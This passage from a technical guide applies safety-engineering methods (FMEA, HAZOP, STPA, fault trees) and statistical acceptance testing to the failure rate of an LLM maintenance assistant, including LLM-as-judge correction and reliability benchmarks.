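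Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models. But it shows that the harm from an error depends on whether someone relies on it. If Moffatt had opened the link before booking, the same wrong sentence would have caused only a minute of confusion. The ruling may not apply to a workshop, where an employer can require technicians to check the manual, though not all of them will.

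The harm an error causes depends on the equipment as well as the reader. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* that the same technical failure in a medical device can be more or less dangerous depending on the patient and the clinical setting. Similarly, if a technician tightens the P-40's bolts to 54 newton metres instead of 45, on a test bench this may damage a thread, while on a pump in service a stretched bolt could cause a leak.

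An organisation can turn this into severity classes. The classes below, invented for the maintenance assistant, each describe the worst credible result if the technician relies on the answer.

| Class | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annoyance | The answer is correct but clumsily worded |
| 2 | Lost time | The assistant declines, although the manual contains the value |
| 3 | Work that someone has to redo | The answer names the wrong sealant |
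| 4 | Damage, or a failure in service | The torque is 54 newton metres instead of 45 |
| 5 | Injury or death | The procedure omits the step that releases hydraulic pressure |

Serious failures are those in classes 3 to 5. An inspection may catch a mistake before it causes harm, but engineers should account for that protection separately because inspectors also miss mistakes.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

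In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and predict the effects of each failure. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes FMEA as a bottom-up method, since it starts from the components. Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI systems in a table that lists typical causes, detection signals and controls for twelve failure modes. The table has no column for effects or severity, presumably because these depend on what the system is used for, so an engineer has to add them.

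The table below does this for three of the twelve modes. It rates severity (S), frequency of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generation: the model states a torque that no source contains | The retriever missed the torque table, and the model filled the gap | The technician overtightens the bolts | The value is not on the cited page | Block any value that is absent from the cited passage | 4 | 2 | 3 |
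| Tool failure: the search for bulletins times out | The agent treats an empty result as "no bulletin applies" | The technician skips a pressure-release step that a bulletin added | Tool errors rise in the log | Report the failed search to the technician | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Brittleness: "how tight do the pump bolts go?" finds nothing | The search depends on part numbers | The assistant declines, and the technician searches the manual | Rewordings of one question get different answers | Ask for the part number | 2 | 4 | 4 |

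Many organisations multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*, then start with the failure that has the highest number. Here the products are 24, 20 and 32, which puts the failure that wastes a technician's time first and the one that could injure somebody last.

The multiplication misleads because the ratings are only ranks. Class 4 is worse than class 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The organisation could equally have numbered its severity classes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in the same order. The products would then be 48, 64 and 32, and the order of priority would reverse, even though the assessment of each failure had not changed.

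*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) examined the ten-point scales that the car industry used. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products when multiplied. A hazardous fault that strikes about one vehicle in three without warning can score 360, the same as an equally common flaw in fit and finish. This happens when engineers have a fairly good chance of catching the hazardous fault during design and no chance of catching the other.

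Wheeler suggests writing the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sorting the codes from highest to lowest. The three failures become 514, 423 and 244, which puts the possible injury at the top. However, a class 5 failure that almost never happens will always outrank a class 4 failure that happens every day. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that the car industry's handbook dropped the product of the ratings in 2019. Engineers now look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives one of three priority levels. This seems better, because the people who fill in such a table have to decide openly how to trade severity against frequency.

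Ratings made for other systems need the same caution. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) rates a stale index as a frequent problem of medium severity that is easy to detect. In a workshop, the severity is higher because the stale passage may contain a superseded torque value, and the problem is easy to detect only for someone who knows that a newer revision exists.

An FMEA is worth doing for almost any knowledge system, because a pipeline has few stages and a small team can work through them quickly. Even Wheeler, who does not use the method himself, accepts that it can reveal something everyone has overlooked when done before a product exists. But each row covers only one failure, so combinations of failures are easy to miss.

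### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system is supposed to do. Engineers developed it for chemical plants and later extended it to software, according to Rausand (2005). In a series of meetings, a team from several disciplines applies a fixed list of guide words to each property of the design. Primatech, a process-safety company, gives the example of an inlet pipe, where "no" plus "flow" produces the deviation "no flow". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

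For the assistant, the intention might be that the technician receives the complete procedure in force, for the unit under repair, before starting work. Four guide words applied to the answer give these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The technician gets no answer | The assistant declines, or the system is down | Lost time (class 2) |
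| Part of | The procedure arrives without one of its warnings | A chunk boundary separates the warning from the steps | Possible injury (class 5) |
| Other than | The technician gets a different procedure | The passage describes another pump or an old revision | Anything from class 3 to class 5 |
| Late | The right procedure arrives after the technician needed it | A bulletin takes effect at 06:00, but the software rebuilds the index at midnight | 18 hours of outdated answers |

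The guide word "no" means that the intention fails and nothing else happens in its place. A wrong procedure therefore belongs under "other than", which keeps the team from treating a refusal and a wrong answer as the same problem.

Considering "late" reveals a hazard that an FMEA could easily miss, because the software rebuilds the index on schedule and nothing is broken. The organisation could remove the hazard by rebuilding the index as part of issuing each bulletin, so that no bulletin takes effect before the assistant can find it.

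The meetings take the most time. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists eleven guide words from IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP. If the team applies all eleven to five properties (the answer, its warnings, its citation, its revision and the units it covers), it has 55 deviations to discuss. At five minutes each, the discussion takes the whole team more than four and a half hours.

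That effort is most useful where people interact with the system, such as when they read an answer or upload new documents. Technicians know what happens in a workshop when a warning is missing, which developers often don't. Rausand notes that the team needs a fairly complete design to examine, but should meet early enough to influence it.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. In this model, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

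Engineers first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then diagram who controls what, including the instructions sent down and the feedback sent back. They then look for *unsafe control actions*, meaning instructions that would lead to a hazard, and work out how each could arise. In the running example, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is a technician working from a procedure that is no longer in force. The document office controls the corpus by issuing and withdrawing revisions, and the assistant's answers direct the technician's work.

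*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a checklist to each control action, which may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For the assistant, checking for prolonged actions reveals an unsafe instruction. At 08:00 a technician asks how to remove the P-40 pump. The assistant retrieves revision C, which is in force. At 10:00 the document office issues revision D, which adds a step to release pressure, and correctly withdraws revision C. The index updates within five minutes, as specified.

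At 10:30 the technician asks, "What comes next?" The designers made the assistant answer follow-up questions from the passages it already has, to keep conversations coherent, so it gives the next step from revision C. The technician then loosens a fitting that is still under pressure.

No single component failed here. The retriever found the right revision, the model's answer matched it, and the office withdrew it on time. The technician followed an answer that had been correct that morning. The design doesn't link the withdrawal of a document to the conversations that already use it. An FMEA lists component failures, so it has no obvious row for this. From the STPA, the engineer can write a safety constraint that the assistant must check the revision before every instruction, including replies to follow-up questions.

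STPA takes the most work of the four methods. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. That is too much work for a fixed pipeline that answers isolated questions, where a HAZOP would probably find most of the same hazards. STPA is worth the effort when an agent chooses its own searches, when the model writes entries into the store, or when several people and programs can change the documents.

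Language models can take over some of the drafting. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA, ten on STPA and ten on fault trees. Models quickly produced useful candidates, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak remedies. Organisations often do these analyses to find the rare hazards, so people should use the time saved to look for what the model left out.

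### Working back from one outcome

To build a fault tree, engineers choose one harmful outcome, called the top event, and work down to its causes. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes how they connect these causes with logical gates until they reach basic events, such as the malfunction of one component. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The trees can become large, and the 126 in *JFTA-Bench* average 140 nodes, but an engineer who knows how often the basic events occur can use the tree to calculate the frequency of the top event.

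Take "superseded procedure presented as current" as the top event. An AND gate joins two causes, because the retriever has to put a superseded document first and the assistant has to leave it unflagged. Below the first cause, an OR gate could list the ways an old document gets there, such as a revision that nobody withdrew or a copy on a wiki page. Suppose that a superseded document comes first in 2% of questions, and that the assistant fails to flag it in 40% of those. Then

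P(top event) = 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008

This is 0.8% of questions, or eight a day. If the organisation adds a filter that removes 95% of superseded documents before retrieval, and retrievals of those documents fall by the same proportion, the rate drops to 0.04% of questions, or 0.4 a day.

The first calculation is correct even if the two causes are related, because the 40% refers only to superseded documents that came first. In general,

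P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B when A has happened. The formula simplifies to P(A) × P(B) only if A and B are independent. Suppose an engineer had instead tested the flag on a random sample of superseded documents, and found that it missed 10% of them. Multiplying 2% by 10% gives two cases a day, a quarter of the true number. The random sample would mislead if, for example, the old documents that came first were mostly ones without a revision date, and the flag relied on that date.

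The estimate of 0.4 cases a day is vulnerable in the same way. It assumes that the assistant still flags 60% of the superseded documents that get past the filter. But if the filter relies on the same revision date, it lets through only the documents that the assistant cannot flag. The share left unflagged then rises from 40% to 100%, which raises the estimate to one case a day.

Removing 95% of superseded *documents* may also remove fewer than 95% of superseded *retrievals*. If the remaining documents are popular and caused a fifth of the original retrievals, the calculation becomes 0.02 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.004, or four cases a day, ten times the first estimate. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that they are independent. The missing date is a common cause that can make two safeguards fail at once.

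A fault tree is worth building for the few outcomes that matter most, if someone can measure how often the events in its branches occur. Without those measurements, the tree can still show where a safeguard would help, but any probability calculated from it is a guess.

### A claim that a test can refute

Once an organisation knows which failures matter, it has to state how rare they must be, precisely enough for an independent assessor to test. Zhao gives the example of a chatbot that handles billing disputes. The organisation should accept a given version for a specified population of customers only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. A serious failure is one rated 3 or higher on a severity scale for that service, such as materially incorrect advice or the disclosure of private account information.

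The upper bound allows for luck in the choice of test cases. If its assumptions hold, the bound falls below the true failure probability in no more than 5% of test campaigns. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability of 1.8% meets the target but the upper bound of 2.9% does not, so the evidence does not support acceptance. It does not prove that the service fails too often either, so the organisation could run more tests before deciding whether to improve or reject it.

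The same form works for the maintenance assistant:

| Element | Claim |
|---|---|
| Users | Technicians in the organisation's own workshops, with the mix of questions they actually ask |
| Unit of use | One question, including any earlier conversation it depends on |
| Severity | Serious failures (classes 3 to 5) |
| Threshold | Below 0.1% of questions |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
| System version | A named combination of model, prompt, index, filter and documents |
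| Validity | Until a set review date, or earlier if the users or the system change materially |

If the claim did not name the users, a test of easy look-ups could satisfy it. If it did not name the version, the organisation could rely on tests of last year's model. The unit of use matters because in cases like the withdrawn revision C, the failure came in reply to a follow-up question, and a test that asked each question in a new conversation would miss it.

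At 1,000 questions a day, the 0.1% threshold allows up to one serious failure a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many of the resulting mistakes are caught and how much harm the rest could do. If inspectors caught nine in ten, about 36 a year would remain. An organisation might accept that if each mistake meant redoing a job, but not if each could injure someone. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a single limit for all serious failures can hide the catastrophic ones.

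A separate and much lower limit for class 5 would be reasonable, but very hard to test. Showing that the assistant meets even the 0.1% target takes about 3,000 representative questions without a serious failure. It is more practical to keep the assistant from answering the most dangerous questions. When a technician asks how to release pressure, for instance, the software could open the approved page without using the model.

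The fault tree gives an early estimate of how far the assistant is from its target. Without the filter, superseded procedures alone cause eight times as many serious failures as the target allows. With the filter, and assuming independence, which is optimistic, they still account for 40% of the allowed failures. All other causes of serious failure must fit within the remaining 60%, a failure rate of 0.06%.

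### Whether declining counts as a failure

A claim also needs a rule for counting refusals. For the maintenance assistant, a needless refusal only wastes time (class 2), so it does not count towards the 0.1%. The rule would have to be different if someone needed an instruction immediately to stop a leak, because the delay could cause damage.

The organisation should set a separate limit on needless refusals, because an assistant that declined every question would meet the 0.1% target. The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per question or per answer. If the assistant declines 600 of 1,000 questions and gets one of the other 400 seriously wrong, its rate of serious errors is 0.1% per question but 0.25% per answer. The target uses the rate per question, but a technician deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate per answer.

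Some answers look like refusals. For example, "No bulletin applies" could be a serious failure if the system gives that answer after a search timed out, when a refusal would be "I could not search the bulletins."

### Comparison with IEC 61508

The standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a plant when the pressure gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. itemis, a software company, lists the bands:

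| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Describing an assistant that stayed just below its target of 0.1% (10⁻³) as SIL 3 would be a serious mistake. Its failure probability would fall in the low-demand band for SIL 3, but the low-demand bands are for functions that face no more than one demand a year, as Pepperl+Fuchs notes. A failure probability of 10⁻³ means about one dangerous failure in a thousand years at that rate, but one every day, or about 4 × 10⁻² an hour, at 1,000 questions a day. The most lenient hourly limit in the table, the upper end of SIL 1, is about 4,000 times lower.

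Even the hourly comparison is only a rough guide, because the assistant does not perform a safety function. A shutdown system fails dangerously when the pressure rises and the plant keeps running, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if a technician relies on it and no later check catches the mistake.

The numbers in the table also apply only to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. According to itemis, nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to faults in software or specifications, so the standard adds requirements for the development process at each level. Zhao does assign probabilities to software failures, arguing that nobody knows in advance which inputs a program will receive. Zhao's view suits a knowledge system better, because the system's failure rate depends on the questions people ask. But a good test result would not be enough to give the assistant a SIL, because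 its development process would also have to meet the standard's requirements.

A new edition of the standard is close, but it will probably not bring LLMs within its bands. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts AI software into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I, and to class II if developers meet additional requirements. Class III is for software that existing safety methods cannot adequately cover, and an LLM would probably fall into it. For this class, the scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. If the organisation needs a true safety function, such as an interlock that keeps a fitting closed while it is under pressure, it should build that function outside the assistant.

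## Measuring the failure rate by testing

The maintenance assistant has to keep serious failures below 0.1% of questions, and the organisation wants 95% confidence that it does. To check this, an engineer asks the assistant questions and counts the wrong answers. The arithmetic is easy if the questions are a random sample of what technicians ask, every answer adds new information and the marking is always right. These conditions rarely hold, and most of the work is allowing for that.

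### Two purposes of testing

Zhao distinguishes two reasons for testing. In *debug testing*, testers look for failures in order to remove the faults behind them, and they choose difficult or suspicious questions. In *acceptance testing*, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the results support a claim about how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and acceptance testing to the driving examination.

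Suppose a tester asks the assistant about superseded revisions, badly scanned tables and bulletins that do not exist, and gets 100 wrong answers to 200 questions. Each wrong answer points to something to repair, but the 50% failure rate is not an estimate of what technicians experience, because the tester chose questions likely to produce errors. A random sample of 200 questions from the log would give a much better estimate, even if it contained only six failures, all from causes the engineers already knew about.

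An engineer also cannot judge reliability by counting the faults that testers have removed. Many of them may be like the bugs in Adams's study of IBM software that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, so removing them would make almost no difference to users.

Zhao places benchmarks of difficult tasks closer to debug testing because their designers pick tasks that expose weaknesses. An assessor can read a benchmark score as a failure rate only if the benchmark's questions match users' questions in kind and frequency, and its marking scheme uses the same definition of failure. The assessor also needs to know how much chance in the choice of questions could have affected the score.

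An engineer can use one set of questions for both purposes if they know how much more often each kind appears in the test than in use, because they can then reweight the results.

### Weighting results by the operational profile

Suppose the engineer tests 250 questions of each kind and finds the failure rates assumed earlier: 1% for look-ups, 2% for procedures, 6% for comparisons and 20% for questions that have no answer in the corpus. The raw failure rate is 7.25%, but it applies only to users who ask the four kinds equally often. For other users, the engineer weights the rates by the operational profile, as before.

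| Mix of questions | Look-ups | Procedures | Comparisons | No answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.25% |
| The organisation's technicians | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Users with harder questions | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 6.6% |

For the users in the last row, the sum is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.8 + 4.0 = 6.6%.

The equal split does not reduce overall precision here. The weighted estimate of 3.0% has a standard error of about 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a simple random sample of 1,000 questions. The equal split also gives a much more precise failure rate for unanswerable questions, the rarest kind. A random sample would include only about 50 of them, leaving the estimated 20% failure rate uncertain by about 11 points either way. With 250, the uncertainty falls to about 5 points.

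Zhao warns that weighting cannot replace observations from regions the test left out. If the test included no unanswerable questions, reweighting its results cannot reveal that the assistant answers a fifth of them when it should decline.

The weights are estimates. The engineer can take them from a log of real questions, but there is no log before launch, and technicians may ask different things once they learn what the assistant is good at. Where nobody can defend exact frequencies, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. For example, if unanswerable questions could make up 5% to 15% of the total, with look-ups making up correspondingly less, the failure rate lies between 3.0% and 4.9%. The organisation should report that range, because a single figure would overstate what it knows.

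### How many tests a target needs

Serious failures are rarer than failures in general, so it takes more tests to measure them. Suppose the assistant's true rate of serious failures is exactly 0.1%, which is just too high. If the engineer draws *n* independent questions at random from the operational profile, the chance of seeing no serious failure is 0.999ⁿ. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a system to 5%, the engineer needs

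0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A system with a higher failure rate would pass even less often. Engineers often estimate the number of failure-free tests needed with the *rule of three*, dividing three by the target rate.

The engineer can also decide in advance to tolerate one failure. The chance of seeing none or one then has to be 5% or less:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

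The smallest solution is 4,742 tests, or about 4,750. Allowing a failure requires more tests, but it gives a good system a better chance of passing.

| Serious failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant with half the permitted failure rate would fail the shortest test almost four times in five. To have a good chance of passing, an organisation needs a system with a failure rate several times lower than its target, or a much longer test.

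The engineer also has to choose the test before seeing any results. Suppose the engineer plans for 2,995 questions, sees one failure, and then carries on to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. This gives a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data, but the engineer has to use one from the start.

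Marking is usually the largest cost. At five minutes an answer, 2,995 answers take an experienced technician about 250 hours. If the engineers then repair a fault that the test revealed, they cannot simply apply the old count to the new version. They shouldn't reuse the same questions either, since a repair aimed at those questions may not help with others.

### Clustered questions

The calculation treats each question as independent evidence, but questions about the same manual tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the engineer writes ten questions about each of 300 manuals. If the software scrambled one manual's tables, several of the ten questions about that manual will probably fail. The engineer therefore learns less from ten questions about one manual than from one question about each of ten manuals.

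The *design effect* measures this loss. If *m* questions share a document, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, then the variance of their average failure rate is

[p(1 − p) / m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for independent questions, and the second is the design effect. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 3,000 answers then give as much information as about 1,580 independent ones, and the failure-free test needs about 5,700 questions instead of about 3,000.

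That figure is a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, not the chance of seeing no failures. Under a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary from document to document, about 4,300 questions would be enough with the same correlation. Engineers rarely know the correlation well enough for the difference to matter, so the larger number is a sensible precaution.

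It would be simpler to ask one question about each of 3,000 of the 20,000 documents, but Zhao also lists users, incidents, retrieval snapshots and caches as things that questions can share. If the engineer runs the whole test in one afternoon, every answer depends on the same build of the index, so the result does not show how often a bad build occurs. Spreading the questions over several weeks would at least give a bad build a chance to appear.

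### When a model marks the answers

An organisation can save most of the marking time by using an LLM as the judge, but the judge also makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right answers that it passes. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 97%. Among 1,000 answers with a true failure rate of 3%, the judge flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 29 of the 970 right ones. The observed failure rate is 5.3%, and more than half the flags are false alarms.

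An engineer who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction for a failure rate, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 3%. The result is (0.053 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.030, or 3.0%.

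The correction depends heavily on the specificity, because most answers are right, and false alarms can outnumber real failures even if the judge flags only a small share of right answers. With the same observed rate of 5.3%, a specificity of 98% would give a true failure rate of 4.2%, and 95% would give 0.4%. At 94% the formula gives an impossible negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a judge that flags right answers nearly as often as wrong ones.

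Few organisations know a judge's specificity to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different scientific reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (97%). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The study included this uncertainty in its results by repeating the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one point, people would have to mark about 1,100 right answers.

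The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every kind of answer. A judge that checks torque values reliably may be much worse at marking answers that compare documents, so the engineer should measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of question.

Another method, PPI++, estimates the failure rate from human marks and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. In a simple version, people mark 500 randomly chosen answers and find that 3.2% are failures. The judge flags 5.6% of those answers and 5.3% of a much larger sample. The difference suggests that the 500 answers contain slightly more failures than average, so the estimate becomes 3.2 + (5.3 − 5.6) = 2.9%. The full method multiplies the difference by a factor chosen to reduce the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. Its drawback is that people must mark answers from the system under test.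 By contrast, an engineer can reuse a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity for a new model, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on that model's answers.

Neither method works well for the 0.1% target, because a judge with a specificity of 97% would raise 30 false alarms for every permitted failure. It makes more sense to use the judge as a filter and have a technician check every answer it flags, which would be about 3% of the total. Since the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the test has to be longer, with about 3,750 questions (2,995 / 0.8) and no confirmed failure, but the technician checks only roughly 110 answers instead of 2,995. The method depends on the judge catching 80% of serious failures in particular. That rate is hard to measure because it requires many known serious failures, which a good system seldom produces.

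### Pooling evidence with HIP-LLM

Some kinds of question are so rare that the engineer will never have enough results to estimate their failure rate well. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a method that combines results from related kinds of question and lets assessors express vague prior beliefs.

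The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. In the simplest case, the belief works like a set of imaginary tests. For example, an assessor who expects 10% of comparisons to fail might give this belief the weight of 50 tests, 5 of which failed. If 6 of 100 real comparisons fail, the updated estimate is (6 + 5) / (100 + 50) = 7.3%. An assessor who expects 2%, with the same weight, gets (6 + 1) / (100 + 50) = 4.7%.

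With *imprecise probability*, the assessors keep the whole range of reasonable beliefs, without having to agree on one, and report the resulting range of answers, here 4.7% to 7.3%. If 60 of 1,000 comparisons fail, the range narrows to 5.8%–6.2% because the evidence now outweighs the beliefs. A wide range means the assessors need more tests before their disagreement stops mattering.

The hierarchy has three levels. At the bottom are narrow kinds of task, which the researchers call subdomains, each with its own success rate *θ*. Related subdomains form a domain, such as coding, and their success rates come from a shared distribution. Its mean *μ* describes how well the model does in that domain, and a second number *ν* describes how closely the subdomains resemble one another. The method estimates both from all the results in the domain, so a subdomain with few tests moves towards its neighbours,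 while one with many tests hardly moves. The imprecision enters here, because assessors give ranges for the numbers that describe their beliefs about *μ* and *ν*. Finally, the method weights the success rates by the operational profile:

p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

*Ωᵢⱼ* is the share of subdomain *j* within domain *i*, and *Wᵢ* is the share of domain *i* in all use.

HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so the assessor's choice of domains matters. For the maintenance assistant, look-ups and procedures could reasonably share a domain, since both depend on finding the right page. Unanswerable questions, however, require the assistant to recognise that no page has the answer. Pooling a few unanswerable questions with thousands of look-ups could lower their estimated failure rate from 20% towards 1% and hide the assistant's worst weakness.

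The researchers tried the method on four models, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. As described earlier, GPT-4o's success rate on the reading mix falls from about 87% to 59% when the harder benchmark dominates. The same change lowers the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the two benchmarks, only from 89% to 85%. The mixes were illustrative and both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that an organisation that does not yet know its operational profile has a reason to prefer a model with similar results across benchmarks.

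The researchers also ran a simulation with a known true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 generated test results. HIP-LLM's central estimates were off by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when weighted by dataset size, and by 0.4 to 1.2 points when weighted by the true operational profile. A much simpler Bayesian method, without pooling or ranges of belief, was off by 1.3 and 0.8 points respectively. HIP-LLM was therefore no more accurate in this test, and correcting the profile helped both methods. However, HIP-LLM also gives a range that shows how much the answer depends on the assessor's beliefs.

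An assessor can also use the method to predict the chance of getting through several tasks without a failure, but the prediction will be too low if it uses only the average failure rate. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, and at that rate a technician has a 54% chance of asking 20 questions without a failure. But the chance is 82% at a rate of 1% and 36% at a rate of 5%, so the actual chance is the average of those two, 59%.

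HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session, so it does not cover agents that remember earlier work. For the maintenance assistant, a question and its follow-ups would have to count as one task.

### Repeated runs and rewording

An LLM can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics, in four groups, to measure this inconsistency and other aspects of dependability.

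| Group | What the metrics cover | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the model's stated confidence matches its results (three metrics) | The model rated its own confidence after each task |
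| Safety | How often the model broke a rule, and how badly | An LLM judge read the record of each task |

Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, including wrong reference answers. Leaving out those 24 tasks raised the models' accuracy and brought their stated confidence closer to their results, so part of their apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the benchmark.

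Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. Across attempts, they tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. This happened even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model picks its most likely next word, partly because servers do not always perform their arithmetic in the same order. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of data. Some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, even though a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle. Larger models were not generally more consistent than smaller ones. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months of releases, but hardly at all on GAIA.

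The measure of consistent outcomes slightly overstates consistency. With only five runs, a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some sets of five look consistent by chance. This inflates the scores of all models, especially the inconsistent ones.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only in a perfect model, and that current agents are far from perfect. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in very different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which makes its failures easier to guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

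The reply is sound for their benchmarks, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. If a system succeeds on 60% of attempts, its true consistency score can lie anywhere between 0.04 and 1. At 99%, the score cannot fall below (2 × 0.99 − 1)² = 0.96. Measuring consistency separately would therefore add little information about the assistant's look-ups, which succeed 99% of the time, and much more about unanswerable questions, where the score could be as low as 0.36. Robustness is different, because near-perfect accuracy on one wording of a question guarantees nothing about accuracy on another.

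*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested question variants and repeated attempts together. Its 544 text and image prompts, grouped in families of four, are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

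Most of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the best models are unusually erratic, but it does show how quickly a small failure rate adds up over several questions. For some of the other models, the gap between getting at least one of four attempts right and getting all four right was far larger, up to 80 percentage points.

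Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would make a failure surprising, so their test is closer to debug testing, and the scores are not failure rates for any group of users. Where the errors occurred is more useful to a maintenance organisation. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. An assistant that reads part numbers off exploded drawings needs separate tests for that task, even if it handles text almost perfectly.

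More runs of each question do not always improve the estimate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran the same safety prompts many times. A small model, Gemma 3N, failed in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. In a larger comparison of four models, the estimated failure rate for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 runs. When Broadwater ran each prompt three times, 82% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure.

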